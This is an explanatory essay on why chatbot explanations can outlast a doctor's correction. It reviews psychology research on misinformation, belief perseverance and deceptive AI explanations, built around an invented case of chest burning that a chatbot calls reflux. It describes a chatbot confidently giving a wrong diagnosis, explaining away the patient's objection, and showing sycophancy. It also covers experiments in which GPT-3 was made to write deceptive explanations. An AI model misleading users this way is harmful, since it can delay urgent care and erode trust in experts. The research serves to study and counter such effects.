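# Why AI-produced explanations can outcompete human expert correction in a user's mind

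## What it means for an explanation to outcompete a correction

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions that they once took to a doctor, a teacher or a search engine. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Some of the answers are wrong, and experts later correct some of the people who accepted them. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to corrections of what they already believe. Researchers have only partly answered the newer question of whether a chatbot's explanation is harder to dislodge than one from another source.

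In an invented case, a woman of fifty-eight climbs the stairs after a heavy dinner and feels a burning behind her breastbone. Her doctor's office is closed, so she describes the feeling to a chatbot. It tells her plainly that this is acid reflux, in which a full stomach presses on the valve above it and acid escapes upward and burns the gullet. When she objects that the burning came on while she was climbing, the chatbot answers that exertion after a meal squeezes the stomach too. This seems to her to explain everything, so she goes to bed. The next day, a doctor who has ten minutes for her says that the explanation is wrong, that burning that comes on with effort may come from the heart, and that she needs tests.

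The chatbot's mistake is plausible. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was likely benign without considering the patient's history. The timing is also realistic. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about symptoms. One of them consulted it about a toothache late at night and saw a dentist the next day.

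### Four outcomes under one name

People naturally say the chatbot won if the patient still believes the reflux explanation when she gets home. They also say this when they mean only that its answer convinced her in the evening, that she went back to believing it a month later, or that she now asks the chatbot before she asks a doctor. These are different outcomes, and a study that measures one may provide no evidence about the others.

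Initial persuasion is the easiest stage to study. Researchers ask people how strongly they believe a claim, show them an AI answer and ask again. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this with 304 people in the United States, who rated claims on a slider from 0 to 100. They distinguished a belief switch, in which a person crosses the midpoint, from a belief shift, the distance a person moves toward the AI's position. A patient who moves from 40 to 70 shows a switch and a shift of 30, while one who moves from 60 to 90 shows only the shift. Participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of trials, and in another 29% they already agreed with it and grew more certain. Nobody then told them that the AI was wrong, so the experiment, like most research on AI persuasion, covers the patient's evening with the AI but not her appointment.

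Testing whether a patient stays convinced by an AI's explanation after her doctor corrects it requires rating her belief before the explanation, after it, and after the correction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) collected all three ratings in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and found that an immediate correction from a chatbot left people believing less than they had at the start. Psychologists have studied corrections for much longer using written stories without AI. They find a continued influence effect, in which people keep using false information in their reasoning after a clear correction. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking (correcting a false claim after people have met it) reduces false beliefs without eliminating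 them, and works best with a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. A doctor may not have time to give that reason in a ten-minute appointment.

She may also accept the doctor's correction on Tuesday and believe again by the end of the month that she has reflux. Only a study that measures belief again after a delay can detect this. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) had people rate headlines, read corrections of the false ones, and rate them again immediately. People rated them a final time about a week later in one experiment and a month later in another. Belief in the false headlines dropped after the correction and then partly returned, but it stayed lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines. *Processing political misinformation* reports a similar partial return over one week.

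Beliefs do not always drift back after a correction. In *Debriefing works*, participants rated fabricated news stories as less truthful at a follow-up after a debriefing than they had at first (20.6 against 28.9). Comparing first and last ratings can show that a correction held, but it would not show whether belief fell further in between and then partly recovered.

Another measure of whether an explanation has outcompeted a correction is whom the user asks about the next symptom. The evidence on this comes mostly from surveys. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults and found that 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine and 32% from AI. PBS cites a Pew Research Center survey with a similar ranking, in which about 85% of adults get health information at least sometimes from health care providers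 and about two in ten from chatbots. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI...* (2026) summarizes a Gallup survey from late 2025, in which 84% of recent AI health users still saw a provider, while 14% had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them.

The source people consult first is a poor guide to which source they believe. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who used AI for health information cited quick advice as a major reason, while only 18% cited information as reliable as a provider's. In the Gallup survey, about a third of recent users distrusted the information they got, and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. A patient can therefore accept everything her doctor tells her and still open the chatbot first next time because it is available late at night.

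Trust in the expert is another separate matter, though closely related to which source the user chooses. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, gave 135 adults a short therapy session with a "Dr. Alex", followed by a second opinion from an AI assistant. Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot playing a doctor, according to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*. When the assistant disagreed with the doctor, participants thought the medicine more uncertain and the doctor lazier. A patient could think less of the doctor in this way and still follow the doctor's advice.

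### The retained share

Suppose the patient rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly she believes that her symptom is reflux. She gives 40 before she opens the chatbot, 70 after its explanation and 55 after seeing the doctor. The retained share is the part of the AI's effect that remains after the correction:

retained share = (belief after correction − baseline) / (belief after the AI's explanation − baseline)

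= (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15 / 30 = 0.5

Half of the change survived. The surviving share would be 0 if the doctor had brought her rating back to 40, and 1 if her rating had not moved at all. The share can also fall outside that range. A final rating of 34 gives −0.2, meaning the correction took her below her starting point, and a rating of 76 gives 1.2, meaning the correction backfired and raised her rating further.

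The ratio is misleading when the AI has barely moved anyone. If a chatbot moves a patient from 40 to 43 and the doctor brings her back to 42, the retained share is two thirds, but the remaining two-point shift is not much to worry about. Averages can also hide differences between patients. If two patients both go from 40 to 70, and one then returns to 40 while the other stays at 70, their average share is 0.5, even though one kept none of the change and the other kept all of it.

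The baseline has a subtler problem. Suppose another patient also starts at 40, never asks a chatbot, hears the same doctor and ends at 20. Compared with her rating, the first patient's 55 is 35 points too high, but the retained share counts only the 15 points above the first patient's own starting rating. Laboratory studies of continued influence usually compare different people. In the standard task, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes it, some readers get a false cause for an event and then a correction, some get only the false cause, and some never see it. A good experiment on chatbots would collect all three ratings and include a group that never saw the AI's claim.

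Researchers report the size of a change in two ways. A percentage point (pp) effect is the difference on a 0 to 100 scale, either between groups or between before and after, so the patient's move from 40 to 70 is 30 pp. A standardized effect size, often written *d* or *g*, divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread, so that readers can compare studies that use different scales. Costello and colleagues give both for an experiment in which a chatbot raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, or *g* = 1.19. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is narrow, probably because each participant had picked a theory they felt unsure about, so the starting ratings were bunched near the middle. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the same 13.6-point change would give a *g* of about 0.45. A standardized effect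 can therefore be large because of who took part as well as what the AI did.

### What a chatbot's answer has that a leaflet lacks

Even a high retained share would not show that AI explanations are special. If a leaflet had also moved the patient to 70, and the same doctor had also left her at 55, the chatbot's explanation would have been no more resistant to correction than the leaflet's. Showing that AI explanations are special requires identifying features that other sources lack and testing whether those features make the explanations harder to correct.

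| Feature | Chatbot answer | Search results | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent prose | Yes, in whatever style the user asks for | Varies by page | Usually |
| Explanation in place of links | One connected account | A list of links, often under an AI summary | One connected account |
| Many claims | Often dozens in one conversation | Many, scattered over pages | A fixed number |
| Fit to the person's question | Uses the details the user types in | Matches the search terms | Same text for everyone |
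| Replies to objections | Yes, at once | Only through a new search | None |
| Agreement with the user | A common tendency, called sycophancy | Depends partly on the wording of the search | None |
| Availability at any hour | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who has it to hand |

Users notice several of these. Ding and Wang's interviewees described web searches as fragmentary and frightening, and AI explanations as more structured and proportionate. One felt calmer after asking the AI and stopped imagining the worst. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* reports that, in open-ended answers, 21 respondents mentioned convenience and immediate access, 20 mentioned plain language, and 16 mentioned the ease of asking follow-up questions. Users can easily underestimate how many claims a conversation contains. Costello and colleagues counted an average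 of 35, about 12 or 13 of them concrete, checkable and relevant to the belief under discussion.

Unlike the other features on the list, availability separates the chatbot mainly from the doctor, since a search engine is also available at any hour. In West Health's figures, 42% of recent AI health users had wanted help outside normal business hours. A doctor with enough time can provide most of the other features by explaining, fitting the explanation to the patient and answering her objections. Some of what looks like an advantage of AI over human experts may therefore be an advantage of an unhurried conversation over a ten-minute one.

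All seven are only candidates, and there is already reason to doubt some of them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of a chatbot dialogue make it reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments substantially weakened the effect, but halving the length of its responses or replacing the whole dialogue with a single tailored message did not. This counts against the idea that back-and-forth conversation is what persuades people, at least when they are first being convinced and the AI is arguing against a falsehood. It leaves open whether the same features help a belief survive a later correction. For example, the chatbot's reply to the patient's objection about the stairs may have added little to her belief that evening but still prepared her to resist the doctor, who raises exactly that point the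 next day.

### Winning and being right

The doctor in the invented case is assumed to be right. Real doctors are sometimes wrong, and when they are, a patient who still believes the chatbot's explanation may be right.

One of Ding and Wang's participants had radiating pain, which an AI suggested could fit shingles. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. Another physician later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the participant lost some trust in the first physician. The AI's explanation won, but it is less clear who was right, since checking the breast may have been sensible. The toothache patient's case is even harder to judge because the dentist came to accept the AI's suggestion. The AI had mentioned irrigation as a possible alternative to extraction. The dentist at first recommended extraction, but agreed to try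 irrigation after the patient asked about it.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation and, in some conditions, a second opinion. When the two always appeared together, people became more willing to depart from the AI in general. They followed it less often when it was wrong (over-reliance) but rejected it more often when it was right (under-reliance).

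For the same reason, no value of the retained share is good in itself. The patient should drop the reflux explanation if the doctor is right and keep it if the chatbot is right, so until she knows, her belief should depend on how reliable each source is. If one of the two must be right, and doctors are right in nine out of ten disputes like this one, her belief in reflux should be near 10. Her current 55 is far too high, but 40 would also be too high, even though the retained share would then be zero and the correction would look like a complete success.

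Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by using claims they already know to be true or false. Wu and colleagues made the AI's answer correct in every fact-checking trial, so participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% as they moved toward it. If the answers had been false, the same shift would have lowered their accuracy. A patient doesn't know at the time which answer is correct. When an AI and a physician differed, Ding and Wang's interviewees typically asked more questions or went to another physician.

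## What laboratory psychology says about correcting false beliefs

In most laboratory experiments on correction, psychologists use invented news reports or case files so they can control what participants learn, in what order, and which part turns out to be false, but the participants have less at stake than a patient with chest pain.

### The warehouse fire

Much of this work has used the same story, in which a fire breaks out at night in a stationery warehouse and the reader follows the investigation through a booklet of short messages. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave the booklet to University of Michigan students in two experiments, part of a project they published in full in 1994. According to an early message, cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in a closet where a short circuit had occurred. Later messages mentioned oily smoke, explosions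 and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. Near the end, some students read that the closet had been empty.

After a ten-minute break spent on another task, the students answered questions that the messages had left open, such as what might have caused the fumes. A coder counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas. In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who saw no correction averaged 3.88 such answers and those who saw one averaged 3.40, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, which had read from the start that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold paint and gas, averaged 1.13. With that group as the baseline, the retained share is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 0.83.

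The effect depended on whether the paint could have caused the fire. Forgetting does not explain it, since 80% of the students who read the correction could recall it. Nor does having paint and gas in mind, because the third group remembered what the store sold just as well but hardly used it in their answers.

In their second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a replacement cause would help correct the false belief. Some students read only that the closet had been empty. Others also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which pointed to arson.

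| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson, no paint or gas | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone had almost no effect. Adding the arson evidence brought the students close to those who had never read about the paint, but students given that evidence still mentioned the paint directly about as often as students who had seen no correction.

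These counts measure something different from what people say they believe. When Johnson and Seifert directly asked the students in the first experiment what caused the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas. A student could therefore know that the closet was empty, not blame the paint for the fire, and still use it to explain the fumes. Likewise, a patient might tell her doctor that she accepts the correction, then take an antacid the next time climbing stairs brings on the burning. Researchers who only asked her to rate her belief in the reflux explanation would miss this.

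### The firefighters who never existed

People sometimes keep a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was made up, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores had nothing to do with performance. The students still judged their ability by the scores.

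Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended this to beliefs about how the world works. Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. In the first experiment, everyone then wrote a page explaining the link. Most of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the cases, had given other students the opposite pattern, and did not know the real relationship. When asked for their personal beliefs, these students still leaned toward the link they had seen.

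The second experiment, with 60 students, is more useful because only some of them wrote an explanation. All of them estimated how many risky answers good and bad firefighters would give to new test questions. Anderson and colleagues subtracted the estimate for bad firefighters from the estimate for good ones, so a positive score meant that the student thought risk-takers make better firefighters. Among students who never learned that the cases were fictitious, the average was 42.1 for those shown successful risk-takers and −38.5 for those shown the reverse, a gap of 80.6 points. Among students who learned the truth, the gap was 36.0 (45% as large) for those who hadn't written an explanation and 67.6 (84% as large) for those who had written one first.

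Each of those averages comes from only ten students. The second experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and never heard the truth, so the students who wrote one may have ended up more convinced because explaining made the belief stronger at the start, not because it made the belief more resistant to correction.

In interviews afterward, none of the students doubted that the cases were fictitious, but they still thought the link was real. One, who had seen the risk-taker succeed, warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Students in that condition often pictured a brave man entering a burning building while a timid one stood by. Students in the other condition pictured a careful man weighing the danger while a reckless one rushed in and put lives at risk. Both pictures are plausible and neither depends on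 the two invented cases, so students could go on believing them after learning that the cases were fictitious.

Anderson and colleagues concede that holding on to such a belief can be reasonable, since looking for a cause may remind people of good evidence they already had. But they had led students to opposite conclusions with equal ease, and the two conclusions can't both be true.

### Why an explanation is harder to remove than a claim

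If the chatbot had told the patient only that she had reflux, her sole reason to believe it would have been the chatbot's word, which the doctor's denial would have directly contradicted. But the chatbot also explained how a full stomach pushes acid upward. That is true in general, and it stays true after the doctor says it is not what happened on the stairs. Her belief therefore still has support after the doctor's correction, just as the students' belief had support in what they knew about courage.

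The explanation also accounts for things she knows at first hand, the heavy dinner and the burning. If she gives it up, she has to explain them another way or leave them unexplained. Johnson and Seifert's students faced the same problem when they read that the closet was empty, because something had still caused the fumes. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, recommends filling the gap with an alternative that is causal, plausible, simple and memorable. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* adds that the alternative should explain as much as the original did and be about as complex.

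Doctors often cannot meet that standard at the appointment. The patient's doctor can say that the burning may come from her heart, but will not know until the tests come back. That is more than a bare denial but much less than a full alternative explanation like the gasoline-soaked rags. For days, the chatbot's explanation may be the only complete one she has, even though the doctor's uncertain answer is the better one to rely on.

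People also draw further conclusions from what they believe, and those conclusions may survive a correction. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. Afterward, they all rated the claim and what they had inferred about the accused person's character and likely behavior. The correction reduced belief in the claim more than it reduced the inferences. A second experiment with 429 Dutch adults gave the same result across several formats of correction. The patient who believes she has reflux may likewise have inferred that her heart is fine, or that climbing stairs is safe after a light meal. "This is not reflux" does not logically contradict either idea, so the doctor would need to ask what else she had concluded.

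The students in the firefighter experiment wrote their own explanations, whereas a chatbot supplies one. Reading an explanation probably commits a person to it less than writing one does. The warehouse experiment shows that a cause people were simply told about can also persist after correction, but neither experiment directly compared supplied explanations with self-written ones.

### Failing to update and failing to retrieve

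Ecker and colleagues' review describes two main accounts of the continued influence effect. Both assume that a correction does not erase the false information but is stored in memory alongside it, and that either can come to mind later.

According to the integration account, corrections fail because of how people process them when they receive them. To revise a belief, people have to hold the old and new information in mind together, notice that they conflict, and rebuild their understanding of the event around the new information. If they don't, they store the correction as one more fact, and their understanding of the event doesn't change. In support, the review cites experiments in which corrections worked better when they helped people notice the conflict. A reported link with working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds, also fitted the account,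 but a later study did not replicate it.

According to the retrieval account, the problem arises later, when people use what they know. A person may have understood the correction, but a cue such as a burning feeling automatically brings back the familiar explanation, while recalling that a doctor rejected it takes more effort. This would explain why continued influence grows with repeated exposure to the false claim, with age, and over time.

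Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tested a simple version of the retrieval account. In two experiments, roughly 950 Americans read mock social media posts about invented candidates. Some posts accused candidates of misconduct, and later posts refuted some of the accusations. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than candidates who had never been accused, by about half a standard deviation immediately and about a quarter after two days. Even in cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen, the penalty was still about a third of a standard deviation after two days, which suggests that forgetting the refutations does not fully explain it. That analysis excluded many participants who had too few such cases, but it agrees with Johnson and Seifert's finding that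 people recall corrections that they fail to use.

The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If patients fail to update, the doctor should show step by step where the chatbot's explanation conflicts with the facts. If they fail to retrieve the correction, a reminder the following week may help more than a longer appointment. Continued influence doesn't always occur, however. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments on people outside politics in which a retraction fully removed the harm done by an accusation, or even overcorrected for it.

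A third possibility is that people do not believe the correction. Cohen and colleagues cite research in which continued influence was notably larger among participants who said they doubted the retraction. That doubt is sometimes sensible, and the worked example at the end of this section starts from such a case.

### Fluency and repetition

A false claim can be convincing for reasons unrelated to its content. People treat familiarity and processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as signs of truth. Repeating a claim therefore makes it more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ecker and colleagues' review gives the example "Deer meat is called veal", which seems truer to people who have seen it before, even if they know that the word is venison. The effect can last for months, and it can persist despite contrary advice from an accurate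 source.

A chatbot's prose is usually fluent, and the chatbot may repeat the same explanation several times in answer to different questions. The theory predicts that this fluency and repetition will raise belief in the explanation. Its prediction about correction is weaker, because a doctor can speak plainly too, and the review reports that simple language and clear graphics help people revise their beliefs. Fluency would favor the chatbot only where the expert's correction is harder to follow than the error, which may be common in medicine. Experimenters also found a simple protection against repetition. When they asked people to judge whether a statement was true on first seeing it, repetition no longer led people to accept contradictions of well-known facts.

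### How much corrections achieve on average

Meta-analyses disagree a great deal about how much of a false belief survives correction, even though they pool many experiments and should give steadier results than a study with ten students in each group.

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Man-pui Sally Chan, covered 52 samples and 6,878 people. Misinformation had a very large effect on belief (*d* between 2.41 and 3.08). Debunking it also had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), but a substantial part of the misinformation's effect persisted afterward (0.75 to 1.06). Dividing the persisting effect by the original one suggests that about a third remained, while subtracting the debunking effect from the original suggests that more than half did. The averages are too rough to show which estimate is more accurate.

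False beliefs persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons for them, which is consistent with the firefighter experiment. A chatbot user who types in her own theory and asks whether it makes sense may resemble those people more than a user who only reads the answer. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of Chan's co-authors, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that merely calling something false, or explaining briefly, is largely ineffective.

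Three years later, *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation persisted much less after correction. The correlation was *r* = −.05, or a *d* of about 0.1, and only just reached statistical significance. The 2017 estimate is at least seven times as large. Both analyses support the claim that corrections do not fully work, but a doctor should worry about a leftover effect of 0.75 and hardly at all about one of 0.1.

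The conditions under which corrections worked better or worse may be more informative than their average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, and when the correction came later. A patient who trusts her chatbot, discusses reflux with it at length and sees a doctor the next day meets all three conditions. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which suggests that a chatbot may be better placed than a doctor to correct its own mistake.

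In a third meta-analysis, Chan and Dolores Albarracin (2023) reported that attempts to debunk misinformation about science had no significant effect on average, with a corrected figure of *d* = 0.11. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure mixed two measures. It counted how far a correction lowered belief as positive, and how far belief remained above that of people who never saw the false claim as negative. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 40 to 80 and a correction lowers it to 60. The correction scores +20 and the persistence scores −20, so the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase (a retained share of 0.5).

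Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the two measures and found an effect of 0.48 for corrections and −0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the correction effect at 0.39 and said they had never claimed that corrections do nothing. They had wanted to know whether corrections fully overcome misinformation, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. Their reply also quotes the average from a 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, *r* = .35, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.75.

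Butler and Simmons make the stronger argument about the headline number, which many readers would take to mean that corrections fail. But Chan and Albarracin also noticed that studies finding weak effects seemed to be missing from the research on correction, and that studies finding little persistence seemed to be missing from the research on persistence. Researchers may be publishing whichever result their field expects, so the research on continued influence may exaggerate how much false beliefs persist.

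The evidence on correcting health myths is fairly encouraging for experts. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,046 people on myths about cancer. Placing a falsehood between two statements of the truth, a popular piece of advice, worked no better than an ordinary refutation, but both were highly effective. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes one study in which rude, affirming and neutral corrections worked equally well. The source can matter more than the tone. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity, qualities most patients would see in their doctor.

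### What became of the backfire effect

For some years, psychologists worried that corrections might make matters worse. First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation*, a guide for journalists, describes three ways this could happen: people might cling harder to a belief that belongs to their worldview, find a false claim more familiar because the correction repeats it, or reject a correction that is too complicated. The guide now treats these backfire effects as exceptions.

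Ecker and colleagues' review reaches a similar view. Corrections that threaten a person's identity have sometimes backfired, and researchers still argue about how worldview affects correction, but most now accept that even these corrections usually help a little. The concern about familiarity now amounts to advice to repeat the false claim once, with a warning, so that people know what is being corrected. Detailed refutations generally work better than plain denials, which counts against the worry about complexity. Since few people's identity is tied to reflux, a doctor who contradicts a chatbot about heartburn has little reason to fear making the average patient believe the chatbot's claim more strongly.

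### How quickly corrections fade

A correction that works at first may not last. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), Chae, Groeling and Song tracked the effect of fact-checks over time in two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. According to a summary of their work, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), people readily updated their beliefs at first, but most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks. The effect faded more slowly in other studies. Wahlheim and colleagues still found some benefit after a month in their experiments with headlines, and Ecker and colleagues' review mentions effects lasting several weeks.

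Chae and his co-authors attribute the fading of corrections to accessibility, meaning that people still know the correction but no longer recall it when they need it. Short prompts to think about accuracy made the corrections last significantly longer. This fits the retrieval account better than the integration account, since a prompt can hardly help someone who never took in the correction.

As the correction fades from memory, the retained share rises only if the false belief lasts longer. If the patient's confidence in reflux fades as fast as her memory of the doctor's reasons, her rating may end up near 40 anyway. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by tracking only the correction. They also need a group that hears the false explanation, never hears a correction, and gives ratings at the same later dates.

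### A worked example with ten claims

People can keep a corrected belief through correct reasoning, as well as through faults of memory or attention. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which misinformation keeps its influence to the extent that people find it more reliable than the correction. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how this could happen when a chatbot gives many reasons and an expert answers only a few.

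The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% has odds of 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose the patient starts at 50% and the chatbot makes ten weak claims in favor of reflux, each with a ratio of 1.25. The doctor has time to refute three, which removes their ratios from the calculation. The doctor then says, without giving further reasons, that the diagnosis is wrong. The patient thinks a doctor is three times as likely to say this when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

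| Stage | Odds of reflux | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 1 | 50% |
| After ten supporting claims | 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.31 | 90% |
| After the doctor refutes three | 1.25⁷ ≈ 4.77 | 83% |
| After the doctor's bare word | 4.77 / 3 ≈ 1.59 | 61% |

The patient has made no arithmetic error and has ignored nothing, yet she leaves the appointment thinking that reflux is more likely than not. Refuting three of the ten claims lowered her estimate by less than eight percentage points. The doctor's opinion alone lowered it by more than twenty, because dividing the odds by three cancels about five claims of this strength. A patient who trusts doctors more might divide by ten and end at 32%. The number of claims also matters, and chatbots often make more than ten in a conversation.

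All of this assumes that the ten claims are independent. Multiplying their ratios is legitimate only if the chance that the chatbot makes any one claim doesn't depend on which others it has made, both if she has reflux and if she doesn't. Ten doctors who examined her separately might come close to meeting this condition, but ten sentences from one chatbot don't, because once its answer favors reflux, it may go on to produce reasons for reflux whatever is wrong with her.

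If she realizes this and concludes that the chatbot would have given her ten supporting claims whether or not her belief was true, the claims together have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her belief returns to 50%. The doctor's word alone then lowers it to 25%. If she instead gives the whole answer as much weight as one of the original claims, her belief is 56% before she hears the doctor and 29% after.

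If the ten claims share a source, the three errors are evidence against that source, so they also weaken the seven claims that the doctor had no time to discuss. If the claims were independent, those seven would be as strong as before. This applies only to what the patient accepted on the chatbot's word. She knows firsthand that she felt the burning after a heavy dinner.

People may not reason this way in practice. Ecker, Prike and colleagues had 292 Americans read invented news stories in which someone made a false claim. Revealing that this person had a conflict of interest reduced readers' reliance on the claim, but directly correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both worked best. But each story contained only one false claim, so the experiment could not show whether discrediting the source becomes more effective, relative to direct correction, when there are ten.

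## Experiments on single AI answers: explanation, detail and confident tone

A chatbot's answer usually combines a verdict, an explanation, supporting facts and a certain tone. When the answer persuades someone, it is hard to tell which part persuaded them. Researchers can separate the effects most easily when people read one prepared answer and cannot reply. These experiments don't test exchanges like the patient's about the stairs, but they do test texts like the first one she read, which stated plainly that she had reflux and explained how acid gets into the gullet.

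### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 true and false news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw an explanation. Some of the feedback in both groups was deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true.

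The explanations came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. The researchers had it complete "This is true because..." or "This is false because..." so that it would argue for either side of the same headline. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

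| Headline | Effect of a deceptive label on belief | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The effects are in points on the five-point scale, which runs four points from end to end. The explanation therefore raised belief in false headlines by about 8% of the scale's range and lowered belief in true ones by about 18% of it. In both rows, the label alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect, so most of the persuasion occurred without an explanation.

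The explanation's share may be even smaller, because the regression appears to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback rather than with participants' beliefs before any feedback. If so, part of the 0.32 could come from honest explanations lowering belief in false headlines more than honest labels did.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison (committed to it before collecting the data). They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or more emotional. Another possibility is that correct ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation, but can fall by three after a deceptive one.

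Other figures for this work circulate because an earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included about 600 people who rated trivia, for a total of 1,192. One of the preprint's sample items is wrong. An aircraft's black box is bright orange, but the preprint lists the statement that it is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive.

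### Who resisted, and which explanations failed

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be true. Suppose an AI says that a headline about a mayor's resignation is true because the mayor resigned on Monday. That explanation is valid even if nobody resigned. If the AI instead said the headline is true because the mayor is unpopular, the explanation would be invalid even if the mayor were unpopular, since unpopular mayors don't always resign. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. Explanations had raised belief by about that much, so an invalid explanation probably raised it little more than a label alone did. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference.

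They conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them. That training might help with some chatbot errors, but probably not with the patient's. If a full stomach had pushed acid into her gullet, she would have felt burning behind the breastbone. The mistake is about what happened in her body, so she can't find it by checking the reasoning.

A habit of careful thinking did not visibly protect people either. The researchers gave participants three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have tempting wrong answers. People who do well on it are usually better at telling true news from false, but in this experiment, scores had no significant relation to how much deceptive labels or explanations swayed people. The analysis was exploratory and three questions measure reflection only roughly, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

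Participants who trusted AI systems more were swayed more by a deceptive label, but trust did not significantly change the additional effect of the explanation. This is consistent with people accepting a label on the AI's word and judging an explanation partly on its content.

The more knowledgeable participants considered themselves about a headline's topic, the more they believed false headlines after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge). Danry and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel they knew the topic. The patient probably also feels that she understands reflux better than she did before dinner.

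### Detail and tone

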